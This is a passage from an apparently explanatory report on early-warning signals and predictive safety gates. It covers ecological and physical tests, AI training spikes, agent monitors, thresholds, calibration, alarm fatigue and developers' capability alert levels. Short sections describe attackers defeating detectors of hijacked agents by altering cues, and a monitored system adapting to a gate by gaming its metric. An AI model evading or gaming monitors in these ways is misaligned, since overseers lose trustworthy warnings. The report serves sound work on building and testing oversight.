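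Fast change makes tipping harder to detect in two ways. A system may cross an ordinary tipping point so quickly that a monitor collects only a handful of readings beforehand. It may also tip because its resting state moves faster than it can follow, even though that state is stable at every moment. Researchers call the second case rate-induced tipping, and a monitor that looks for a loss of stability will miss it.

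### False alarms under favourable assumptions

Even when the conditions hold, the indicators can be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Boettiger and Hastings measured this using three time series from a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a glaciation. They fitted two models to each series, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a saddle-node tipping point. They generated 500 artificial series from each model and checked how well a rising variance distinguished the two groups.

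They calculated the variance in a moving window half as long as the series, and used Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 (always falling) to 1 (always rising), to measure how consistently the variance rose. For comparison, they tested a method that fits both models to a series and determines which makes the readings more likely.

| Series | Readings | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: model fitting | Detection at 5% false alarms: variance | Detection at 5% false alarms: model fitting |
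|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 49% | 55% | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 81% | 35% | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 93% | 0% | 5.4% | 100% |

For the ice core, variance did no better than an alarm that went off at random in 90% of cases, which would have a 90% detection rate and a 90% false alarm rate. The tests were also favourable, because the artificial "approaching" series came from a model with the kind of tipping point the indicator depends on.

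Model fitting had an extra advantage because it fitted the same two models that generated the artificial data. Its perfect score on the ice core therefore shows that 121 readings can contain a usable signal, but it doesn't show that the method would do as well on a system that follows neither model.

Autocorrelation in a single series can also rise by chance. In one simulation of a stable system, it rose with a $\tau$ of 0.7. The standard significance test for $\tau$ doesn't protect against this because it assumes independent values, and neighbouring windows share most of their readings.

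### The prosecutor's fallacy

Many early tests of these indicators checked whether variance or autocorrelation had risen before historical collapses. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how selecting cases this way can create a warning signal where none exists. The prosecutor's fallacy, named after an error in criminal trials, is to confuse the chance that a random innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a matching person is innocent. The first chance can be tiny while the second is much larger, particularly if millions of people could have matched.

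Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population with fixed birth and death conditions, so no tipping point was approaching. The population could still die out if chance took it below a critical size, and in 266 runs it did. They cut each of these records off just before the collapse and calculated the warning indicators. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common in the collapsed runs than in the simulations as a whole.

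A population has to move a long way in one direction before it collapses by chance. If that movement takes up enough of the last window of readings, both indicators rise, because the movement adds variance and makes neighbouring readings similar.

Boettiger and Hastings count these warnings as false even though all 266 populations collapsed. They argue that, when the forecast would have been made, the population was still being pulled back towards its normal size and would probably have recovered. Other populations made similar excursions and did recover, but a study of collapses leaves them out. The model-fitting method did not falsely detect an approaching tipping point in any of the 266 runs, although Boettiger and Hastings don't consider it immune to this error.

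Archives of AI incidents have the same bias because they contain only failures. If logs from ten failed runs all show more erratic behaviour near the end, an investigator still has to find out how often successful runs show it too. Repeated experiments avoid this bias if researchers keep the logs from every run.

### Tests on brains, beehives and a heated tube

Epileptic seizures were once a popular example of critical slowing down. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz tested the idea in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019). They used 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures and about 1,650 brain sites. They compared the four hours before each seizure with the rest of the recording, and repeated the comparison with randomly shuffled seizure times.

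About one site in seven passed the shuffling test, and at most of those the indicators pointed to *faster* recovery before a seizure. After further checks, only two or three patients showed signs of slowing down, at 1% to 2% of their sites. Much of the variation in the indicators followed a 24-hour cycle. A study that compared a few hours before a seizure with a few hours at another time of day could easily mistake sleep for a warning. (An AI service with busy afternoons and quiet nights would need the same precaution.)

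*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) analysed temperatures from ten honey bee hives in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. The team measured how well each indicator ranked the collapsing hives above the survivors, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

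| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling average temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The two classic indicators did no better than guessing. The best score, 0.66, could be luck, since there were only ten hives. Still, the result makes sense, because in the team's models a colony approaches collapse through a steady decline in the number of bees. A monitor that tracked only fluctuations in such a system would miss the warning in the level itself.

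The team's simulated colonies did slow down, but detecting this statistically took about 1,600 days of readings. A year of readings was not enough at any sampling rate. Proverbio and colleagues therefore separate three requirements: the system must be capable of slowing down, the available readings must reveal the slowing, and the slowing must distinguish systems that will tip from those that won't. The bees met the first requirement in theory but did not meet the other two in practice.

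The indicators work in some experiments. Boettiger and colleagues cite experiments in which laboratory populations of yeast and of cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as researchers pushed them towards collapse. They also cite an experiment in which a whole lake showed warning signs, with a neighbouring lake as the control. In all of these experiments, the researchers knew roughly where the tipping point was and approached it deliberately.

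In *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, Pavithran and Sujith (2021) blew air through a metre-long tube past an electrically heated mesh. When the heating is increased slowly, the tube abruptly begins to produce loud, self-sustaining sound at about 600 watts. The same instability can wreck rocket engines and gas turbines. The team raised the voltage at different speeds while a sensor measured the pressure 10,000 times a second.

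Autocorrelation rose well before the loud sound began, and a threshold of 0.4 gave an early warning at every speed shown. Variance rose only when the sound began, which was too late for a warning. Autocorrelation was partly detecting a faint, regular tone emerging from the background noise, so it may not give the same early warning in systems that change suddenly without oscillating.

The warning time shrank as the voltage rose faster, roughly in proportion to

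$$r^{-0.76},$$

where $r$ is the rate of increase. At ten times the rate, only about a sixth of the warning time remains. An operator who needs a fixed number of seconds to cut the heating could therefore rely on the signal during a slow increase but not during a fast one, even though the indicator behaves correctly in both.

### Tests on AI systems

Few direct tests have been done on AI systems, and most use signals other than variance and autocorrelation. The closest test concerns *loss spikes*, sudden jumps in a neural network's error (its loss) during training. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to do a form of addition. They set warning thresholds on one group of runs and tested them on another.

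Their simplest rule uses "roughness", the typical change between successive readings of the logarithm of the loss, divided by the overall spread of those readings. For a series that fluctuates steadily, this equals

$$\sqrt{2(1-a)},$$

where $a$ is again the correlation between neighbours. Roughness is 1 when $a$ is 0.5 and falls to 0.45 when $a$ is 0.9. A warning for low roughness is thus, in effect, a warning for high autocorrelation.

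The rule warned of all 23 spikes in the test runs, with 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 training updates. Random alarms at that rate would fall within the 500 updates before a given spike about 11% of the time, so the rule did much better than chance. A more elaborate rule, based on the geometry of the loss history, warned of 22. But a loss that drifts smoothly in one direction also has low roughness, so the result doesn't establish that the network was recovering more slowly from disturbances.

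Nobody has shown that the rule works on large models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the training of a family of language models with up to 375 billion parameters. It reports that the gradient norm, the size of the correction computed at each update, gives little warning of a spike. The norm rises so close to the onset that the rise may be part of the spike.

Monitoring a better-chosen variable may help. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied spikes that ruin a run after long, apparently healthy training. Rounding error in the network's output layer grew rapidly before these spikes. Training with less precise numbers made the spikes happen sooner, which suggests that the error helps cause them. This signal is specific to one mechanism, but an engineer would know what to measure and repair for that mechanism.

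Several studies look at *grokking*, in which a network's accuracy on new examples suddenly jumps long after it has learned its training examples. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tracks a statistic that falls as variation in the network concentrates in fewer directions. The statistic's distance from a critical value explained 54% of the variation in the time left before the jump. The paper reports an average warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from the first prediction with an error below 20%. However, someone watching the run couldn't tell which prediction that was, and the fit used only runs that did grok.

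A signal that comes before every sudden jump may also appear in runs that never jump. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), a measure called the commutator defect rose before grokking in all 11 runs where the rise was detectable. With the slowest training, it rose when only 2.6% of the time to grokking had passed. But *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) compared tasks that led to grokking with tasks that didn't, and found that the same measure separated them only in retrospect.

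It is unclear whether grokking should even produce slowing down. The first of these studies likens its results to critical slowing down. By contrast, *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) models the jump as a chance escape over a barrier, which happens sooner when training is noisier. If that account is right, grokking is one of the jumps that happen without this warning. The main support for the account comes from a deliberately simple model, so the disagreement remains open.

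Sudden failures in a language model's output are closer to what a safety monitor is meant to catch. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied responses that fall into endless repetition. It compared simple signals, such as recent repetition and the model's confidence, with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read the model's internal activity. Every threshold was set to allow false alarms on about 5% of healthy responses. The table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop began, counting only looping responses that triggered an alarm.

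| Model | Random alarms | Best simple signal | Probe | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 25% | 30% | 66% | 172 tokens before the loop |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 36% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 20% | 26% | 108 tokens after |

(The simple signals in the table are those that raised an alarm on at least 90% of looping responses.) Repetition and high confidence become visible only once the loop has started, so they detect the failure without predicting it. The probes predicted many loops in two of the three models, but Llama's figure fell to 20% on types of prompt absent from its probe's training data. These limitations didn't show up in conventional scores. A rule that triggered only when a response hit its length limit scored almost perfectly at classifying whole responses, even though it could never give advance warning of a loop.

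Researchers have tried to predict shifts from acceptable to undesirable content with formulas based on how the model works. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) calculates how many acceptable outputs will come before the switch from how the model's attention mechanism weighs the conversation so far. It correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 15 of 16 cases, excluding two others near the boundary. A follow-up, *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), recalculates the forecast after every turn. Unlike critical slowing down, this approach predicts when the shift will happen, but it needs access to the model's internals and a description of what counts as good and bad output.

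The closest test of slowing down in dialogue used conversations between people. In *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026), the variance of a measure of emotional misunderstanding was clearly higher in the five turns just before a discussion between Wikipedia editors turned hostile. When the researchers moved the window back by one turn, the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, so a moderator would have had almost no time to step in.

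No one seems to have published a test of variance or autocorrelation as warning signs in the runs of software agents. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) finds that agents can fail abruptly as a task requires them to keep track of more things. It also finds that errors in an agent's picture of its surroundings generally came before its first invalid action. In a sandbox, where the true state is known, a monitor could check the agent's picture against that state directly instead of inferring trouble from fluctuations.

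### Practical signs of a shrinking margin

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes more direct warning signs for robots but does not test them. They include repeated replanning, rising uncertainty, frequent activation of safety filters, tasks that take longer than usual, a weakening grip on objects and more frequent human intervention.

A rise in how often a safety filter intervenes is a warning sign that doesn't depend on any theory of tipping points. If a filter normally corrects a robot's movements twice an hour and today corrects them six times an hour, the increase is evidence that the robot is approaching its limits more often, whether or not its recovery from disturbances has slowed. The count is also easy to interpret with little data. If corrections occur independently at an average of two an hour, about one hour in 60 will have six or more by chance.

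Replanning, task time and filter activations can also rise because the task is harder. A robot replans more in a crowded room and takes longer with an awkward object, and neither means that it is about to fail. Frequent filter activations may even mean that the filter is working. To find out whether these measures predict violations, a team would have to record them in every run, compare safe and unsafe runs of similar difficulty, and check that any rise came early enough for someone to respond.

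## False alarms, missed violations and the choice of threshold

A rising count of filter activations, or a predicted 30% chance of a data leak, leads to action only if somebody has chosen a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but causes more false alarms, so the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Suppose that an intervention costs $C$ whether or not the alarm is correct, and that it always prevents a violation that would do harm $L$. If the probability of a violation is $p$, waiting costs $pL$ on average and intervening costs $C$. Intervening is cheaper when

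$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose the owner would pay 10 dollars to avoid the late dinner caused by switching off the stove, and a violation does 2,000 dollars of damage on average. The threshold is then 10/2,000, or 0.5%. The 20% threshold in the invented settings for the kitchen gate would be right only if the average damage were 50 dollars, five times the cost of a late dinner. The damage figure has to be an average over all violations, most of which burn nothing, rather than the cost of a house fire.

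If the intervention works only a fraction $e$ of the time, the threshold rises to $C/(eL)$. If the intervention is a message that causes the same delay but that the owner reads in time only half the time, sending it would be justified only at a predicted risk of at least 1%. After the point of no return, $e$ is zero, so no predicted risk justifies intervening.

Some interventions also spoil runs that would have gone well. Let $r$ be the chance that intervening rescues a run that was heading for failure, $d$ the chance that it ruins a good one, and $S$ the cost of a ruined run. Ignoring other costs, intervening pays when $p\,rL$ exceeds $(1-p)\,dS$, which gives

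$$p > \frac{dS}{rL + dS}.$$

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a ruined run is as bad as a failed one, so the threshold is $d/(r+d)$. A small language model, the critic, predicted whether an agent would fail its task. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic ranked runs well, with an AUROC (the chance that a random failing run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one) of 0.94. Even so, on a set of multi-step questions, interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to about 38%.

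Much of the drop in performance came from the interruptions themselves. A second agent answered 57% of the questions correctly when left alone, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when the system interrupted it just as often but at random.

On simulated household tasks, where the second agent failed 89% of the time, a 50-task pilot gave estimates of 12% for $r$ and 56% for $d$. The threshold failure rate was therefore 82%, and the resulting prediction that interventions would help was correct, though the best statistically significant gain in the full test was only 2.8 percentage points. The pilot's percentages are consistent with only 16 successful runs, of which interventions spoiled 9, so the estimate of $d$ is rough. These rates cover every task, including those where the critic never intervened. They can be used to decide whether to switch a gate on, but setting a threshold for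 individual alarms requires $r$ and $d$ for the interrupted runs alone.

The failures were unfinished tasks, but a safety violation may be far worse than a spoiled task. If it is 100 times as bad, the same poor intervention is worth using when the predicted risk is above about 4.5%.

### Calibration

These thresholds work only if the monitor's forecasts are *calibrated*, meaning that violations follow 2% of its 2% forecasts, 30% of its 30% forecasts, and so on. With the threshold at 0.5%, a monitor that outputs 0.2% when the true risk is 1% will fail to trigger an alarm when it should.

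To check calibration, engineers sort past forecasts into groups and compare the average forecast in each group with how often the event happened. Across three agents, the average gap for the critic built by Vasudev and colleagues was between 13 and 36 percentage points. They corrected it with *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every forecast by a constant $T$ fitted to separate data:

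$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For one agent, the correction used $T = 8.81$, which turns a forecast of 99% into 63%. Even after the correction, the average gap was 13 to 15 points for all three agents. An error that large may be tolerable near a threshold of 60%, but it makes a threshold of 0.5% meaningless.

Language models that estimate risk directly can be overconfident too. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) shows a model the early, innocent-looking steps of a run and asks whether the run will end in an unethical act. Most models' estimates clustered at the extremes, while human ratings were spread fairly evenly. The benchmark compares the models' estimates with human ratings, not with how often such runs go wrong, so it doesn't fully test calibration.

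A calibrated forecast can still be useless. If one run in a hundred contains a violation, a monitor that outputs 1% for every run is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between runs.

### Rare violations

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor, SafetyDrift, flagged 94.7% of the runs that contained a violation and 11.8% of those that did not. With violations in 53% of the test runs, 90% of its alarms were correct.

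Now suppose that only one run in a thousand contains a violation. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are violations and the monitor catches about 95. It also raises false alarms on 11.8% of the other 99,900, which is about 11,800 runs. Only 0.8% of its alarms are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms, or *precision*, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate.

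| Base rate | Alarms that are correct | False alarms for each correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (the test) | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 47% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 7.5% | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 124 |

A gate with low precision can still be worth using. Precision is the probability of a violation given an alarm, so the cost rule applies to it. If a violation is 100 times as bad as an intervention, acting on alarms is worthwhile whenever more than 1% of them are correct. The gate is then worth using at a base rate of 1%, but at 0.1% it does more harm than good.

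If violations become rarer but otherwise look the same, engineers can at least recalibrate the forecasts by multiplying the odds of each one by the new base-rate odds divided by the old. For example, if the share of runs with violations falls from 53% to 0.1%, a forecast of 90% becomes 0.8%.

The false positive rate is uncertain because it comes from only 34 safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori give a 95% interval of 5% to 27%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, precision would then be between 0.4% and 1.9%. The false positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct at that base rate. Establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 safe runs without a false alarm.

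Most published tests don't show how well a detector works when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal behaviour in records of agents' actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied the share. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks.

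That precision also depended on the harmless runs in the test. It was 11.7% when they were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were designed to resemble attacks. A test that includes only harmless runs that are easy to tell from attacks will therefore understate false alarms, even if its base rate is realistic.

*PreAct-Bench* considers a base rate of 8%, taken from the share of user requests to chatbots that are malicious. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor misses at most 25% of the bad runs and at least 70% of its alarms are correct. No model met both conditions. GPT-5.4 raised no measurable false alarms but missed 31% of the bad runs, while Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but just 35% of its alarms were correct.

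When engineers don't know the base rate of misuse, they can set the threshold from harmless runs alone, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) does. This fixes the false positive rate however rare misuse is. But if a monitor's scores are coarse, there may not be a threshold with a low enough false positive rate. If the monitor gives 3% of harmless runs its highest possible score, every threshold that can trigger an alarm has a false positive rate of at least 3%.

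### Repeated checks within a run

A low false alarm rate per check can add up over a run. The gate that wrongly altered 1% of compliant actions had about a 40% chance of interrupting a run of 50, assuming independent errors. The true figure will usually be lower, because successive checks share most of their history and their errors tend to be correlated, but the rate per check still can't be used as the rate per run.

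*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on agents answering questions. After each step, another language model estimated the chance of success, and a simple rule stopped the run if the estimate fell below 40%. The rule stopped 60% of the runs that would have succeeded, though someone might expect the threshold to limit that share to 40%.

Recalibrating the scores did not solve the problem of false alarms, because a run that eventually succeeds may pass through a moment when its chance of success really is 35%. An alarm raised then counts as false once the run succeeds, even though the forecast was accurate.

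The remedy is to calibrate on whole runs, as with conformal prediction, by taking the most alarming score from each of a set of successful runs and using those scores to set the threshold. At least 59 successful runs are needed to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a false positive rate of at most 5% per run. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues also combine the scores instead of reacting to one bad reading. Their method estimates

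$$M_t = \frac{\Pr(\text{scores so far} \mid \text{the run will fail})}{\Pr(\text{scores so far} \mid \text{the run will succeed})}.$$

Suppose that a low score appears at 30% of steps in failing runs and 10% of steps in successful ones, independently at each step. Each low score then multiplies $M$ by 3, and each normal score multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If these probabilities are exact, raising the alarm when $M$ reaches 20 keeps the false positive rate at or below 1/20, or 5%, however long the run lasts. If $M$ starts at 1, three low scores in a row raise it to 27, which is enough to trigger the alarm.

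In practice the method has to estimate these probabilities, so the exact guarantee no longer holds. It instead sets the threshold from the worst values of $M$ in successful runs. With false alarms capped at 40% on the same questions, it caught 78% of the failing runs and stopped 31% of the successful ones. A whole-run threshold on the raw scores caught 36% of the failing runs and stopped 12% of the successful ones.

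*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as a sequential decision in which the monitor must, after each piece of output, either raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested whether a simpler approach, with one threshold for the whole run, might be good enough. They compared it with two versions of E-valuator on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations.

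The simple threshold kept false alarms within the chosen limits and caught bad outputs roughly as well as the other methods. It flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than the sequential tests. Part of that advantage may come from averaging the delay only over the bad runs that each method caught. A method that also catches difficult cases, but late, will look slower even if it catches the easy ones just as early.

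The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice of rule. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one data set using a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80% in another using a general-purpose safety classifier. The same procedure can limit missed violations instead of false alarms, but calibrating it this way requires enough recorded violations, and setting a low limit on misses caused many false alarms.

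### Requiring several alarms in a row

Another way to reduce false alarms is to act only after several consecutive alarms. The table is based on the assumption that the checks are independent and that each raises an alarm 5% of the time in a safe run and 80% of the time once the run has become dangerous.

| Alarms required in a row | Safe 25-step runs interrupted | Average checks until the gate acts in a dangerous run |
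|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.3% | 4.8 |

Requiring three alarms instead of one nearly eliminates needless interruptions but delays the gate by about 3.5 steps. A delay of that length would use up almost all of SafetyDrift's average lead time of 3.7 steps. Requiring two alarms is a better compromise here because it removes most false alarms and delays the gate by only 1.5 steps.

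Requiring three alarms before intervening doesn't help if false alarms persist. SafetyDrift's risk levels never fell in the recorded runs, so an agent that wrongly triggered an alarm at one step would normally trigger it again at the next. The rule would then mostly delay both correct and false interventions. It works best when errors come from brief noise, such as a single bad camera image.

### Prevented violations leave no record

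Once a gate acts on its forecasts, a correct alarm and a false one look the same. If the gate blocks an email, no leak occurs, and nobody can tell from the log whether the email would have leaked anything.

Retraining a monitor on a log that records interrupted runs as safe can undo the protection. Suppose 45 of 100 runs that reached a certain position used to end in a violation, and a gate now stops every run there. The new log shows no violations in 100 runs. A monitor trained on it would rate the position as safe, the gate would stop intervening, and the violations would return. Engineers should therefore record the outcome of an interrupted run as unknown rather than safe.

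An observe-only period before deployment avoids this problem but can't detect later changes. To detect those, a gate can let a random share of flagged runs continue. If it lets 5% continue, each one represents 20 flagged runs. In the example of 100,000 runs, about 590 flagged runs would continue, and about 5 of them would end in a violation. Scaling up gives an estimate of roughly 95 violations among all flagged runs, but chance alone could put that estimate anywhere from 20 to 180.

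Those five violations are real, so this method suits only cases where the harm is small, such as a badly formatted report. Where the harm could be leaked customer records, evaluators would have to restart the flagged runs in a sandbox, as Shen and colleagues did with failed coding runs.

Vasudev and colleagues ran the same tasks with and without interventions, so they could count rescued and ruined runs. But agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so some runs can appear rescued or ruined by chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, half its failures will appear rescued and half its successes ruined even when nobody intervenes. The comparison therefore also requires running the agent twice without the gate, to measure how much of the apparent effect is chance.

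### Forecasts from a system without the gate

Forecasts are usually based on data from uninterrupted runs. Those data don't cover what an agent does just after one of its actions is blocked, and it may then behave in ways that never appeared there.

Vasudev and colleagues observed that when the critic made an agent undo its first action, the agent often dropped a correct answer and began an unnecessary search. The change of approach triggered more interventions until the agent reached its limit of three, and many such runs never recovered. Nearly all the harm in matched runs came from interventions at the first two steps. The team recommends not intervening that early, which makes sense for answering questions but would be dangerous if an agent's first action could delete a database.

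Thresholds can also fail when the tools or tasks change for other reasons. Abbasi and colleagues simulated a move to unfamiliar software by hiding all tool names from detectors trained with those names visible. One detector's false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. Training the second detector with some tool names randomly hidden kept its rate at about 5% to 7%.

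Moving detectors to a different benchmark was even harder. None of the detectors trained on one collection of agent runs did better than chance on another, although some did very well when trained and tested within the second collection. The detectors had probably learned to recognize how their training collection was made. A language model that was not trained on either collection, but was prompted to look for actions the user had not asked for, reached an AUROC of 0.93. At a 2% attack rate, however, about nine in ten of its alarms would still have been false.

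The usual remedy is to collect new runs with the gate on, record each intervention, and recalibrate. When Abbasi and colleagues adjusted thresholds using 200 unlabeled new runs, they reduced one detector's false positive rate to between 22% and 31%, but another detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks after the same adjustment. At least some of the new runs therefore need labels before anyone relies on the new threshold.

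### Alarm fatigue

In the example of 100,000 runs, reviewing every alarm by hand would mean checking about 11,900 alarms to find 95 violations. At five minutes each, that is roughly 1,000 hours of work. Reviewers who find nothing wrong more than a hundred times in a row will probably start approving runs without looking closely.

A more sensitive monitor can be less safe if its false alarms lead reviewers to ignore more of the correct ones. Suppose that lowering the threshold raises the detection rate from 90% to 95%, but the extra false alarms cut the share of correct alarms that reviewers act on from 90% to 60%. The share of violations stopped then falls from 81% to 57%.

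The numbers in that example are invented. Few studies seem to have directly measured fatigue among people who supervise AI agents. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) warns that a high false alarm rate can overwhelm human oversight, but it measures the monitors' errors and not the reviewers' behaviour.

One remedy is to set the threshold according to how many alarms people can handle. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes experiments in which reviewers could examine only 2% of runs. With that limit, a system with 100,000 runs would need a threshold high enough to flag no more than 2,000. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, similarly recommend using a monitor with low precision to rank runs for review. Ranking works well for audits of finished runs, but a gate that must act within seconds needs an automatic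 response for most alarms, with people reviewing only the few that justify the delay.

### Adaptation to the gate

A signal may also stop working because the system, or an attacker, responds to the gate. Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors could lose most or all of their ability to catch attacks when an attacker changed a cue they relied on, although the team didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have succeeded.

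A system can adapt to a gate even when no attacker is involved. Suppose a gate pauses a robot whenever it replans more than five times, and engineers then train the robot to finish tasks with fewer pauses. The robot may learn to plan better, or it may learn to keep following a bad plan. Either would lower the replanning count, but following a bad plan would also increase the risk.

Designers can reduce the problem by using measurements that the monitored system can't influence, such as an independent position sensor, and by keeping the monitor's scores out of the system's training. Some adaptation will remain, so designers also need to keep checking the signal against actual outcomes, in sandboxes or in runs with randomly withheld interventions. Evaluations still rarely include attackers who know about the monitor; only one of the eleven in the audit did.

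### What a fair test should report

A test of a predictive gate should let readers work out what would happen in their own system. At a minimum, they need:

1. The number of safe and unsafe runs, with intervals for the detection and false positive rates, and the precision at several realistic base rates.
2. False alarms per run as well as per check, including results on safe runs that resemble violations.
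3. A threshold fixed before the test, and test tasks that did not appear in the training data.
4. Lead times at a stated false positive rate, counting only warnings that left enough time to intervene. ProbGuard's longest warning was 15.84 seconds at a threshold with no false alarms and 38.66 seconds at stricter ones.
5. Violations and completed tasks with the gate on and off, with repeated runs to measure chance variation.
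6. Results after the system or an attacker has had a chance to adapt.

A monitor should also be compared with strong, simple baselines. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that served simulated airline and retail customers and sometimes stopped before finishing the job. A monitor that read the agent's internal activity had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Counting the steps in a run scored 0.716, because failing runs tended to be longer. The monitor therefore improved on random guessing by 0.287, but on the step count by only 0.071.

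The most important baseline for a predictive gate is a well-tuned check of the system's current state. This check should have the same measurements and the same memory of the run, trigger the same intervention, and use a limit chosen on the same training data to give the same false positive rate. Dhodapkar and Pishori tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 for their own monitor but compared it with a keyword rule that had only one setting.

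Suppose a forecasting gate prevents 90% of runway excursions, and a check at 3.5 metres prevents 80% with no more false alarms. The forecast then adds only 10 percentage points. Comparing the gate with a check at 5 metres would make the forecast seem responsible for the whole 90%, because that check prevents no excursions if steering takes 3 seconds to work.

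## Early warning thresholds between one AI model and the next

AI developers may need months of warning that a model will leave its safe operating region, while a taxiing aircraft needs seconds. A developer may judge a model acceptable with its present safeguards as long as certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, stay below a *capability threshold*. The developer can check this only by testing, which it does every few months or before a major release. An ability can therefore cross the threshold between tests, and stronger safeguards may take months to build.

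One approach is to set an *alert level* below the threshold. The gap between the two is the *safety buffer*. Like the runway check at 3.5 metres, the buffer relies on a forecast that assumes a fixed speed.

### How large the buffer should be

If abilities improve steadily, the buffer $B$ has to satisfy

$$B \ge g\,(I + P),$$

where $g$ is the improvement per month, $I$ the number of months between tests and $P$ the number of months needed to prepare safeguards. As with a hazard gate's horizon, the interval counts in full, because a model may just miss the alert level at one test.

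Here is an example with invented numbers. A test of dangerous biological skills has a maximum score of 100, and the threshold is 70. The developer's best score rises by 2 points a month. The developer tests every four months and needs five months to put new safeguards in place. The buffer should therefore be 2 × (4 + 5) = 18 points, which puts the alert level at 52. The table shows the worst case, in which the January score is just below the alert level.

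| Case | First alarm | Score reaches 70 | Safeguards ready | Months unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert level at 52 | May | October | October | 0 |
| Alert level at 60, allowing only for preparation | May | June | October | 4 |
| Alert level at 52, progress doubles | May | Mid-May | October | 4.5 |
| Alert level at 52, progress doubles, monthly tests | February | Mid-May | July | 1.5 |

More frequent tests help, but they can't fully make up for the faster progress. At 4 points a month, the score rises 18 points in four and a half months, and the safeguards alone take five months. The developer would have to lower the alert level or start work on the safeguards before any alert.

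Low-cost tests can be run at shorter intervals. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, starts with preliminary, low-cost tests and includes "pre-hazard thresholds" as well as hazardous ones. But low-cost tests may understate what a model can do. If the score could be 5 points too low, the buffer needs to be 5 points larger.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but a single new model might gain 18 points at once. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its risk assessment.

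A developer can also withhold a model until the safeguards are ready. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. Withholding a model takes effect almost immediately, so the buffer is less important for misuse by customers. But withholding does much less to prevent theft of the model, or harm the model does while the company's own staff use it. The buffer is most valuable for those dangers because they begin as soon as the model exists.

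### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve developers have published policies for severe risks. Of these, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the policy for Google DeepMind's models, is closest to the design above. It defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without extra safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. "Early warning evaluations" measure how close a model is to each level. The alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so it is a forecast as well as a lower limit.

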